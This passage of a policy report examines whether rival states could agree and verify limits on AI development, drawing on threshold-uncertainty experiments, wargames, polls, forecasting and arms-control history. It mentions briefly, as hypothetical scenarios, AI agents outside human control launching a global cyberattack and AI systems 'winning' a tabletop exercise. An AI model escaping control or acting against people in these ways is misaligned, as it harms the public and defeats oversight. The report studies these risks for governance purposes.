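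Pledges became less reliable as the threshold became less certain. Players facing the widest range proposed higher targets than those who knew the threshold, but bought only about half as many chips. They said they had used proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. When the threshold was known, almost everyone kept their pledges, because breaking them would have hurt them too. An ambitious joint declaration on AI safety may therefore be a poor guide to what its signatories will do.

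### How communication and warnings help

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better information arriving partway through a negotiation increases cooperation. They had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six. Most groups began knowing only that the threshold for their combined contributions lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation, and it did not do so reliably. One possible reason is that players had already contributed too little or lost too much trust to recover by the time the warning arrived.

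In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group contributed enough when the players knew the threshold. Groups did worst when players knew neither the threshold nor the odds of each possible value. This condition most closely matches AI, where experts disagree about which capabilities would be dangerous and there are no agreed odds for them. Groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

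Communication also helped in other experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Tavoni and colleagues in which three poor players had to contribute in the first three rounds while three rich ones could not. Groups whose members could then make pledges were much more likely to avoid the catastrophe, because the rich players pledged to catch up. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication improved outcomes even in culturally mixed groups, though it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders. Talks between Washington and Beijing could therefore help if both sides want an agreement to work, but they would do less to restrain a government that had already decided to cheat.

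### From students to governments and companies

The most obvious difference is the size of the stakes. The prize in the race was £2. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20, which they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose money. Experiments with such small payments cannot show whether a government that feared defeat or a company that feared bankruptcy would be more cautious or more reckless than these players.

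The students chose alone in a few minutes, while companies and governments can consult experts and renegotiate. The experimenters counted every move correctly and enforced the payoffs, so players who made pledges never had to worry about hidden progress or forged reports. This probably made cooperation easier than it would be outside the laboratory.

For these reasons, the percentages do not predict how real developers would behave, and the experiments do not show that rivals would choose unsafe methods 56% of the time. A difference between groups that played under different conditions is better evidence, especially if theory predicted it. The effect of an uncertain threshold meets this standard, but the effect of falling behind in the race does not. The threshold effect was large, followed from the incentives, and resembled one that Hurlstone and colleagues found in a different game.

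For AI, the threshold results suggest that disagreement about where danger begins could damage cooperation more than disagreement about how bad a disaster would be. This may not apply to a government that doubts there will be any catastrophe, because even the smallest loss in the students' game was bad enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The threshold results also show that Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing makes a demanding assumption when it supposes that both firms know how far they can safely go.

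The chip games may also understate the danger from a single defector. When the threshold and the loss were both known, two groups still failed because one member in each bought far fewer chips than pledged. The other members' chips still counted towards the total, whereas one AI developer might cause a disaster alone, however careful the others were.

Negotiators could set a limit of their own, such as a cap on the compute used to train a model. Both sides would know the limit, but exceeding it would not automatically bring disaster, so they would have to punish violations themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate treaties. Where fear of an uncertain threshold fails to restrain countries, they recommend penalties such as trade restrictions on those that stay outside the treaty.

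## Role-play exercises, surveys and forecasts

Role-play exercises give players more choices than the chip games, in which students could only buy chips or keep their money. Players take the parts of governments or companies and can spy, bargain, form alliances or do something the organisers never thought of. A facilitator describes a situation, the players decide what to do, and the facilitator works out what happens next. The players' freedom makes these exercises more lifelike than laboratory games but harder to learn from, because so much differs between sessions that the cause of any one result is usually a matter of opinion.

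*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises ranging from short discussions to wargames that last more than a week and can take a year to plan. The main ones on AI are tabletop exercises, which take a few hours. Some designers want to learn how experts understand a problem, some want new policy options, and some want to teach. An exercise comes close to an experiment only when its designers run it under different conditions and compare the results.

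### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried a free-form role-play about AI strategy in 2017, and by 2019 they had turned it into a structured game, Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted about four and a half hours on average.

Two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play companies, such as Google or Baidu. Each turn, the teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others will do, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. Each team gets two policy actions per turn and also divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. The facilitator tracks scores for each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and uses them to decide whether later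 moves succeed.

Several of these rules favour a race. Teams must choose their moves before they can see whether a rival has held back. A team that spends a policy action on a treaty has only one left that turn, though it can still allocate its research. The designers also set out to create race-like conditions, and one of their two stated aims was to make people aware of catastrophic risks. Other features favour cooperation, since only four teams have to agree and a player who trusts the wrong rival risks only losing a game.

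An expert in structured interviewing asked the three senior facilitators what usually happened in the games. They recalled that international agreements came up repeatedly, as did challenges to whether those agreements would hold. They considered cooperation crucial to avoiding catastrophe, but found that the interests of companies and governments were hard to align. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Such recollections can identify a pattern but not how often agreements fail, and people who have run a game for years may mistake some of its rules for facts about the world.

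In one online game of this type, the player in charge of Alphabet, Google's parent company, pursued AGI research in violation of an American-led agreement and then admitted it. The facilitator later thought it would have been more realistic for Alphabet to try to keep the work secret, with dice deciding whether it succeeded. By then it was too late to change this, because Alphabet had already assigned its researchers. Aarne and Petrie's condition depends on the delay before detection, which was close to zero in this game only because the player chose to admit the violation.

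The characters that designers give the players may affect the outcome as much as the rules do. In one session of the AI Futures tabletop exercise, the American government was unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In another session, China was the unusually competent and worried government, and it would accept neither a risk to human survival nor American dominance. The companies and Europe behaved much as one would expect. China had much less leverage than the United States had had, and the AI systems, which a player also represented, won easily. Two sessions prove little, but an exercise that starts with a willing and capable American government leaves out a large part of the problem.

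### Exercises with one government at the table

RAND, an American research organisation, has held far more sessions than the Intelligence Rising team, but in a different format. By October 2025, according to Girven, its researchers had run 52 two-hour sessions on nine imagined crises involving AGI. These totalled more than 1,400 player hours, which implies an average of at least 13 players per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has since put its number of sessions in the hundreds. Girven says the sessions are meant to improve preparedness rather than to predict events.

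*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the RAND exercise most relevant to cooperation. The players acted as senior advisers to the American president. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

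The advisers who worried most about falling behind wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

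This is useful evidence because the players had the same briefing. It supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that the same situation can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on what each side thinks winning is worth. It also suggests that an American delegation might have to negotiate at home before it could negotiate with Beijing. The players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company had really built AGI. If a government struggles to check a claim by one of its own companies, it will find it even harder to check a rival's.

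However, the scenario opens with a rival's crash programme and a 12-month deadline, which makes restraint look like a disadvantage. All the players also represented the American side. They could recommend an approach to Beijing, but they could not find out how Beijing would respond, so the exercise could not produce an agreement or test whether one would last.

Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions about a global cyberattack by AI agents outside anyone's control. The players proposed incompatible responses, depending on whom they blamed. In a similar crisis, a pause agreed between rivals could collapse even though neither had broken it, if each government suspected the other of launching the agents. In RAND's largest published set of sessions, also part of *Infinite Potential*, 119 participants responded in ten sessions to a pandemic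 caused by an AI-generated virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

In 2026 RAND's European branch ran the same kind of exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the government, for large-scale cyberattacks. The second turn removed the government's leverage by introducing a rival open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Europe could face this problem in any agreement, because its influence rests on access to its market, which matters little to someone who has already copied a model.

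Human players also took only the American side in an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held with members of two House committees on 21 July 2026. A bipartisan group played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the agent as trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An opponent built from a record of hacking can help people practise defending a network, but it is a poor guide to whether Beijing would accept a limit. Pham and colleagues' race experiments are another reason for caution, because giving language models a different persona transformed how they played.

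### American polls on superintelligence

Surveys reach many more people than role-play exercises do, but require less of each participant. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues cite the Institute's own polling from that month, in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

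The Institute was campaigning for much the same condition that its poll tested. That does not make the result wrong, but the sponsor chose the question. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed the ban, would probably have asked a different one. It argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. The condition in the 64% result, as Roussel and colleagues report it, is about safety, not China's actions.

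Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the result. But that poll dates from May 2023 and found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, which someone can believe and still oppose a ban. A YouGov poll that spring found that only 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, since "risks to humanity" covers far more than extinction.

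About 60% of Americans also supported the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Roussel and colleagues take such figures as a sign that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. The polls show widespread concern, but they cannot show that it has grown, because each asked about something different. They also cover only Americans, and a pact with China would need the consent of the Communist Party's leadership, which does not have to win elections.

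### Support for a limit and for its price

Even a perfectly neutral question about a shared limit would not tell a negotiator what they most need to know. Three questions would distinguish between the two games described earlier and Roussel and colleagues' "Safe harmony" world, where racing is so dangerous that a state pauses whatever its rival does. The table gives the answers that fit each.

| Question | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Safe harmony |
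|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it better for both countries to stop than for both to continue?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Should ours stop if the other stops?** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Should ours stop even if the other continues?** | No | No | Yes |

Most people in a country could tell a survey that they favor mutual restraint even if the country was about to break its promise. In all four worlds of Roussel and colleagues' model, a state does better when both states pause than when both race, including in the world where both end up racing. A large majority for mutual restraint is therefore compatible with almost any outcome.

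The other two questions introduce the drawbacks of a limit. Suppose that everyone in the 64% majority had assumed that China would stop too. If 22% of these supporters changed their minds on learning that it would not, support would fall just below 50%. Respondents may also change their minds if told that a limit would mean slower growth or inspectors in American data centres.

### Expert opinion and the value of a deal

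Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about danger, which affects how tempting it is to cheat on an agreement. According to Roussel and colleagues, median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The questions were different, so the gap between these figures is not a simple measure of disagreement.

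They can still show how much depends on expert opinion. Aarne and Petrie's condition for keeping a deal is an example, using the same illustrative figures as before except for the chance of catastrophe in an open race. If that chance is 5%, the other side must discover cheating within about five months, but if it is 31%, the other side has nearly twelve. A government that trusted the higher figure could accept much slower inspections. This would be risky, though, because the researchers were not estimating the danger of a race between two states, and the rival's leaders may trust the lower figure.

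Public statements by experts are weaker evidence than surveys, because people who disagree don't sign. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unlike the letter, the declaration specified no limit or duration, so a company could sign it without slowing down.

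### Forecasting an agreement

In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Three months later, the two governments announced a new dialogue on AI. This does not prove him wrong, since a dialogue is not an arms control agreement, but his judgement does not specify what would. It has no probability or deadline and does not define an agreement. A forecast that others can check needs all three, as well as resolution terms, which are the exact conditions under which the answer counts as yes.

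How a forecasting question defines its terms can determine the answer. If official talks are enough, the United States and China met the condition in Geneva in May 2024. If they must jointly accept a limit on some use of AI, their November 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons probably qualifies. If both must restrict their own developers and let the other side check, both events fall far short. The same forecaster could reasonably consider one version of the question settled and another very unlikely. This also applies to multilateral agreements, since the Seoul Ministerial Statement would satisfy a question about declarations but not one about binding duties.

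Deadlines matter almost as much. If the chance of a binding agreement were a steady 10% a year, it would be 41% over five years. A signed agreement can also fail. If a forecaster gave a 30% chance that Washington and Beijing would sign by a certain date, and a 40% chance that a signed agreement would survive three years, that would imply only a 12% chance of both.

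## Past agreements between rival states

Rival states have made agreements about weapons for centuries, so there is a record of how such agreements fare, in addition to forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes arms control as the exception, since states usually compete in military technology without agreed limits.

### When arms control works

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They conclude that success depends on how much states want a limit and whether they can make it work.

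How much states want to restrict a weapon depends mainly on its military value compared with the horror it causes. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, but they are also far more useful in war, and states have been much readier to give up gas. Fear of retaliation matters too. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

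A limit is easier to maintain when few states have to agree, when they can see whether the others comply, and when the rule is simple. In the early twentieth century, states accepted submarines and bombers but tried to restrict their use. Those rules collapsed in wartime, while complete bans on blinding lasers and exploding bullets have largely held. The American-Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little difference.

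These conclusions rest on historical judgement, and it is hard to judge a weapon's military value independently of whether the ban on it held. After a ban fails, historians can easily conclude that the weapon was too useful to give up.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals may pay for an arms race, even when a deal would leave both better off, because the inspections needed to rule out cheating can also expose military weaknesses. A state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere, but an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

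In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance of catching an effort that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the cheat gains from the new weapon, and *k* is what the effort costs. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, a deal can deter cheating when

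[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left-hand side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because the weapon works and everyone sees it or because the other side detects the effort first. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. Suppose also that satellites and spies catch 30% of secret efforts, and that any inspections good enough to catch more than 60% would reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the deal. All these numbers are invented.

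| | λ | *G* | Detection needed | Possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful weapon** | 10% | 40 | 22% | Without inspectors |
| **More decisive weapon** | 10% | 60 | 44% | With inspectors |
| **Decisive weapon, quicker to build** | 15% | 60 | 76% | None |

In the last row, inspections that would satisfy the inspecting state are unsafe for the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

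"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" finds a conflict between verifying an agreement and protecting the inspected state's security in three periods that account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. One is the period after the Gulf War of 1991, when international inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both concealed his weapons programmes and protected his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the inspectors. American officials took this as a sign that the programmes continued, and the United States invaded in 2003.

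Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could see a battleship during the years it took to build. Talks on armies and air forces failed. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how small its stocks of war material were.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the problem. The United States first asked for inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. It later proposed close monitoring of a single factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues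 that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. The INF Treaty fits this argument, as Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985.

### Weapons with civilian counterparts

Nearly every military technology has civilian uses, but this complicates some agreements more than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and by their integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use them. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access, which exposes more secrets if the technology is widely used.

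| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no deals |

The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, in part because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in hardened silos, which looked nothing like a space centre, and the two sides signed their first limits. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. Once a civilian spacecraft could dock with another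 satellite, it could also sabotage one, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The effect of technology is harder to isolate than it appears in the table. Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile agreement to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress the change in the missiles themselves. Both changes happened within a few years, and relations between the superpowers also improved.

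### The Baruch Plan and the 1963 test ban

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The authority would have had wide inspection powers, and no country could have vetoed penalties for violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had its own bomb project, wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first and refused to give up its veto over penalties. The plan failed at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

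On paper, this plan had stronger checks and penalties than the other four agreements described here. But it required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its project while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet counterproposal required the Americans to disarm before they knew whether anyone else was building a bomb. No inspection technique could settle who should go first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues similarly that current rivals must both be open to a bargain before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it.

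By 1963 both superpowers had large arsenals, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and the public feared radioactive fallout. Both governments wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it would tolerate, not on seismology.

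The two governments and Britain settled the matter by leaving out underground tests. Their treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. It had no inspectors and no court. A country that discovered a breach could withdraw at three months' notice and resume testing. None of the three tested in the atmosphere again. France and China had not signed, and France continued until 1974 and China until 1980.

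The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. An earlier informal moratorium was less successful. The Soviet Union ended it in 1961 with a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret. The explosions were easy to detect, but the United States was not ready to resume its own atmospheric tests until April 1962.

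### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already renounced them in 1969. It had nuclear weapons, saw little military use for biological ones and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The convention provided for no inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

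The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

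The technology made cheating easy to hide. Daley explains that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and that the building around it may contain unrelated commercial secrets. Later talks on inspections also failed over disputes about commercial confidentiality, research on defences and export controls. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as the only agreement on a technology that is widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they consider it badly flawed.

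Governments did more to check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Members had to declare their weapons and destroy them under international inspection, and inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. Any member may request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, though none did so in the first 25 years. Armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so inspectors learned little about the rest of a country's forces. The greater worry was that inspections would expose trade secrets, and according to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to prevent this.

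By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, which totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine after joining. The United States bombed Syrian military sites in 2017 and 2018, and the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in an attempted murder in Salisbury, which Russia denied. Western governments imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats in response.

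Inspectors could verify that a known stockpile was gone, but they could not guarantee that a government had declared everything. Penalties also depended on which governments were willing to act. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Syria used gas because it did not fear retribution, as its victims could not respond in kind.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and aerosols. The extra ultraviolet radiation would have harmed everyone, including people in the countries that produced the gases. The largest producers also expected to sell substitutes, so a ban threatened their business much less.

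The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join would lose access to more suppliers and customers as membership grew. In 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay poorer ones for the extra cost of switching. The members also repeatedly tightened the limits, from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on Earth.Org, puts the eventual reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 98%.

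Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production of ozone-depleting gases, and scientists check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. No country had reported the breach, and scientists took several years to detect it. That was soon enough to protect the ozone layer because it changes slowly.

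Not every breach called for a penalty. When Russia missed its 1996 deadline amid economic collapse, other countries helped pay for the rest of its phase-out. A threat of trade sanctions would have done little to provide the money or new factories it needed.

### What treaty evaluations find

Five well-known cases can show how an agreement worked or failed, but not how often treaties succeed. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) draws on broader evidence. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman says the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. They reviewed all 224 and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

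Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that showed any potential to make those treaties work better. When treaties did have an effect, they did so more by changing norms and habits than through long-term legal processes.

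This is discouraging for an AI treaty, which would probably resemble a security agreement more than a trade agreement. But the treaties that researchers have evaluated are not a random sample of the more than 250,000 that exist. Treaties with enforcement may also differ from the rest in other ways, since governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply or when violations are easy to see. In trade, a country can also punish one partner by raising tariffs on that partner's goods alone, while it is much harder to resume an AI race against only one rival.

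An evaluation can also miss a treaty's effect if it compares members with countries that stayed out. If a treaty leads companies everywhere to adopt a safer product, members and non-members will improve together, and the comparison will show no effect. Some of the Montreal Protocol's benefits could have spread this way.

### High compliance and modest promises

Legal scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes have argued that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement. They attribute most failures to vague wording, lack of capacity or unexpected change, and conclude that help and consultation work better than punishment. Russia's missed deadline for phasing out CFCs fits this view.

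Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but disputed that this showed enforcement matters little. In their analogy, a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it now plays easier music. Similarly, if states avoid promises they could not enforce, their compliance record will look good even though enforcement matters a great deal.

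Downs and colleagues measured the "depth" of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each country punishes a breach by abandoning the deal for two periods. As the cut gets bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. Even a threat to abandon the deal forever could sustain a cut of only about 37%.

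Several arms treaties look shallow by this measure. The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly existing levels. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. The 1963 test ban did more to protect the atmosphere than to restrain the arms race, because underground testing remained legal. In trade, by contrast, governments strengthened penalties as they made deeper commitments. The World Trade Organization made it much harder for a government to block a ruling against itself.

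The argument is weaker for some of the deepest arms treaties. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles without a formal system of penalties. Downs and colleagues discount it and later treaties because the Soviet political system was disappearing, but it dates from 1987, before the Soviet bloc collapsed. They also cite economists who thought that the Montreal Protocol largely recorded cuts that countries were already willing to make. That doubt was reasonable for the protocol's early years but is harder to apply to the later phase-outs, for which poorer countries received money.

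Detection does not guarantee a response either. Downs and colleagues cite evidence that the United States missed most Japanese violations of the 1922 Washington naval treaty, and that domestic politics held it back when it did know of a breach. This somewhat undermines Coe and Vaynman's claim that spies could police the treaty, though they argue that the missed violations were too small to matter. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids acting on breaches in order to protect the negotiating process. In the 1980s, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the biological weapons ban but stayed in the convention itself.

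### How AI compares

The table sets a limit on training advanced AI beside the five cases.

| | Could rivals see a breach from outside? | Would inspectors learn other secrets? | What could states use instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | Only partly | Yes | Conventional weapons |
| **1963 test ban** | Yes | No inspectors needed | Underground tests |
| **Biological weapons** | Rarely | Yes | Other weapons |
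| **Chemical weapons** | Use more easily than stocks | Some, mainly commercial | Other weapons |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Yes, but slowly | Few | New chemicals |
| **Limit on AI training** | The data centre, but not what it computes | Yes, military and commercial | Existing or smaller models |

States' interests in AI most closely resemble those behind the Baruch Plan. If governments believe that advanced AI could give one of them a decisive advantage, they will value it as they valued the bomb, and the leading and trailing states will again disagree about who should give up what first. Fear of an accident that would harm everyone favors agreement, as fear of fallout did in 1963. But people could measure fallout, while the danger from a future AI system remains disputed. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until someone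 had used them.

A ban on "AI" would be far too vague. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to banning industrialisation in the nineteenth century. States did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, so they might also restrict particular uses of AI. The American-Chinese understanding on human control of nuclear weapons is one such restriction. It is clear, and the two states give up little by keeping it, but Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a state could observe whether an adversary was keeping limits on AI in nuclear command.

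A limit on training compute would give inspectors something more visible to look for, because large data centres need a great deal of power and thousands of chips. But Daley warns that better methods may later produce the same capability with less compute, or improve a model without a new training run. A government could then obey the limit and still build what the other side feared.

Data centres are easier to find than secret biological laboratories but harder to inspect safely than nuclear plants, because one cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, researchers, spies and the armed forces. Inspectors could learn how quickly a country can expand its computing and where its weak points are. Software is also easier to change than missiles, so a state might alter a system as soon as the inspectors left. Researchers are developing chips and cryptographic methods that might prove compliance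 without exposing secrets, much as the INF sensor was meant to.

Daley describes how these difficulties could make one another worse. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage. Better AI can speed up this cycle because it helps inspectors extract secrets from the data they collect, as well as detect cheating.

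Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be widely used and its military versions to be hard to tell apart from its civilian ones, and conclude that efforts to control it will face insurmountable problems. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they excluded technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and much of AI belongs in that group. Their history of missiles also shows that a technology can become easier to monitor. If states built separate data centres for the largest training runs, the purpose of those buildings might be easier to recognise.

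They suggest that governments should instead restrict behaviour that others can observe. A pact against using AI to attack hospitals or power grids would not require access to anyone's data centres. But the other side could respond only after an attack, so the pact would be a poor safeguard against a system that its own developers could not control.

The number of parties is more favourable to an agreement, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. Scharre and Lamberth see the concentrated supply of advanced chips as another advantage, although export controls may encourage the excluded country to make its own chips. If computing became cheaper, more developers would enter the field, and an agreement between two powers could become as hard to police as one on drones.

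Private companies own most AI technology, as they did with CFCs and industrial chemicals. CFC makers could replace one product with another, but a developer that gives up its most capable model may have nothing equally valuable to sell. The remedies used in the Montreal Protocol could still help. Governments could deny advanced chips or market access to countries that stayed outside an agreement, and pay or share benefits with those that joined. These measures would work less well on the United States and China than on smaller countries, because each has a large domestic market and much of the AI industry.

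AI also leaves less time to detect a breach before it becomes irreversible. The ozone layer could tolerate several years of illegal CFC production, and inspectors could watch workers destroy a chemical stockpile. A developer can copy a trained model quickly, and no inspector can be sure of finding every copy. Parties to an agreement on training would therefore have to detect cheating before the training run finished and be ready to respond. The United States was not ready when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

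Daley proposes a more modest bargain. Each government would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without any cap on what it builds. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, this would be fairly shallow, so it would need less enforcement than a pause. It would still give each side earlier warning of the other's progress. Daley acknowledges that a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

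## Past cooperation on technical standards and industrial safety

Rivals also make agreements about civilian technology, where the stakes are usually lower than in arms control. Mobile phone networks are the closest precedent for common AI standards, because Europe, the United States and China each backed a different system before settling on a shared one.

### Three standards for 3G

In the late 1990s engineers were designing the third generation (3G) of mobile networks to carry data as well as calls. The American company Qualcomm proposed CDMA2000, which built on networks that already used its technology. Europe's telecommunications standards institute chose W-CDMA, which Japan's NTT had invented and Nokia and Ericsson championed, according to the blog Samizdata (2012). China backed TD-SCDMA, developed by a state research academy, the Chinese manufacturer Datang and Germany's Siemens.

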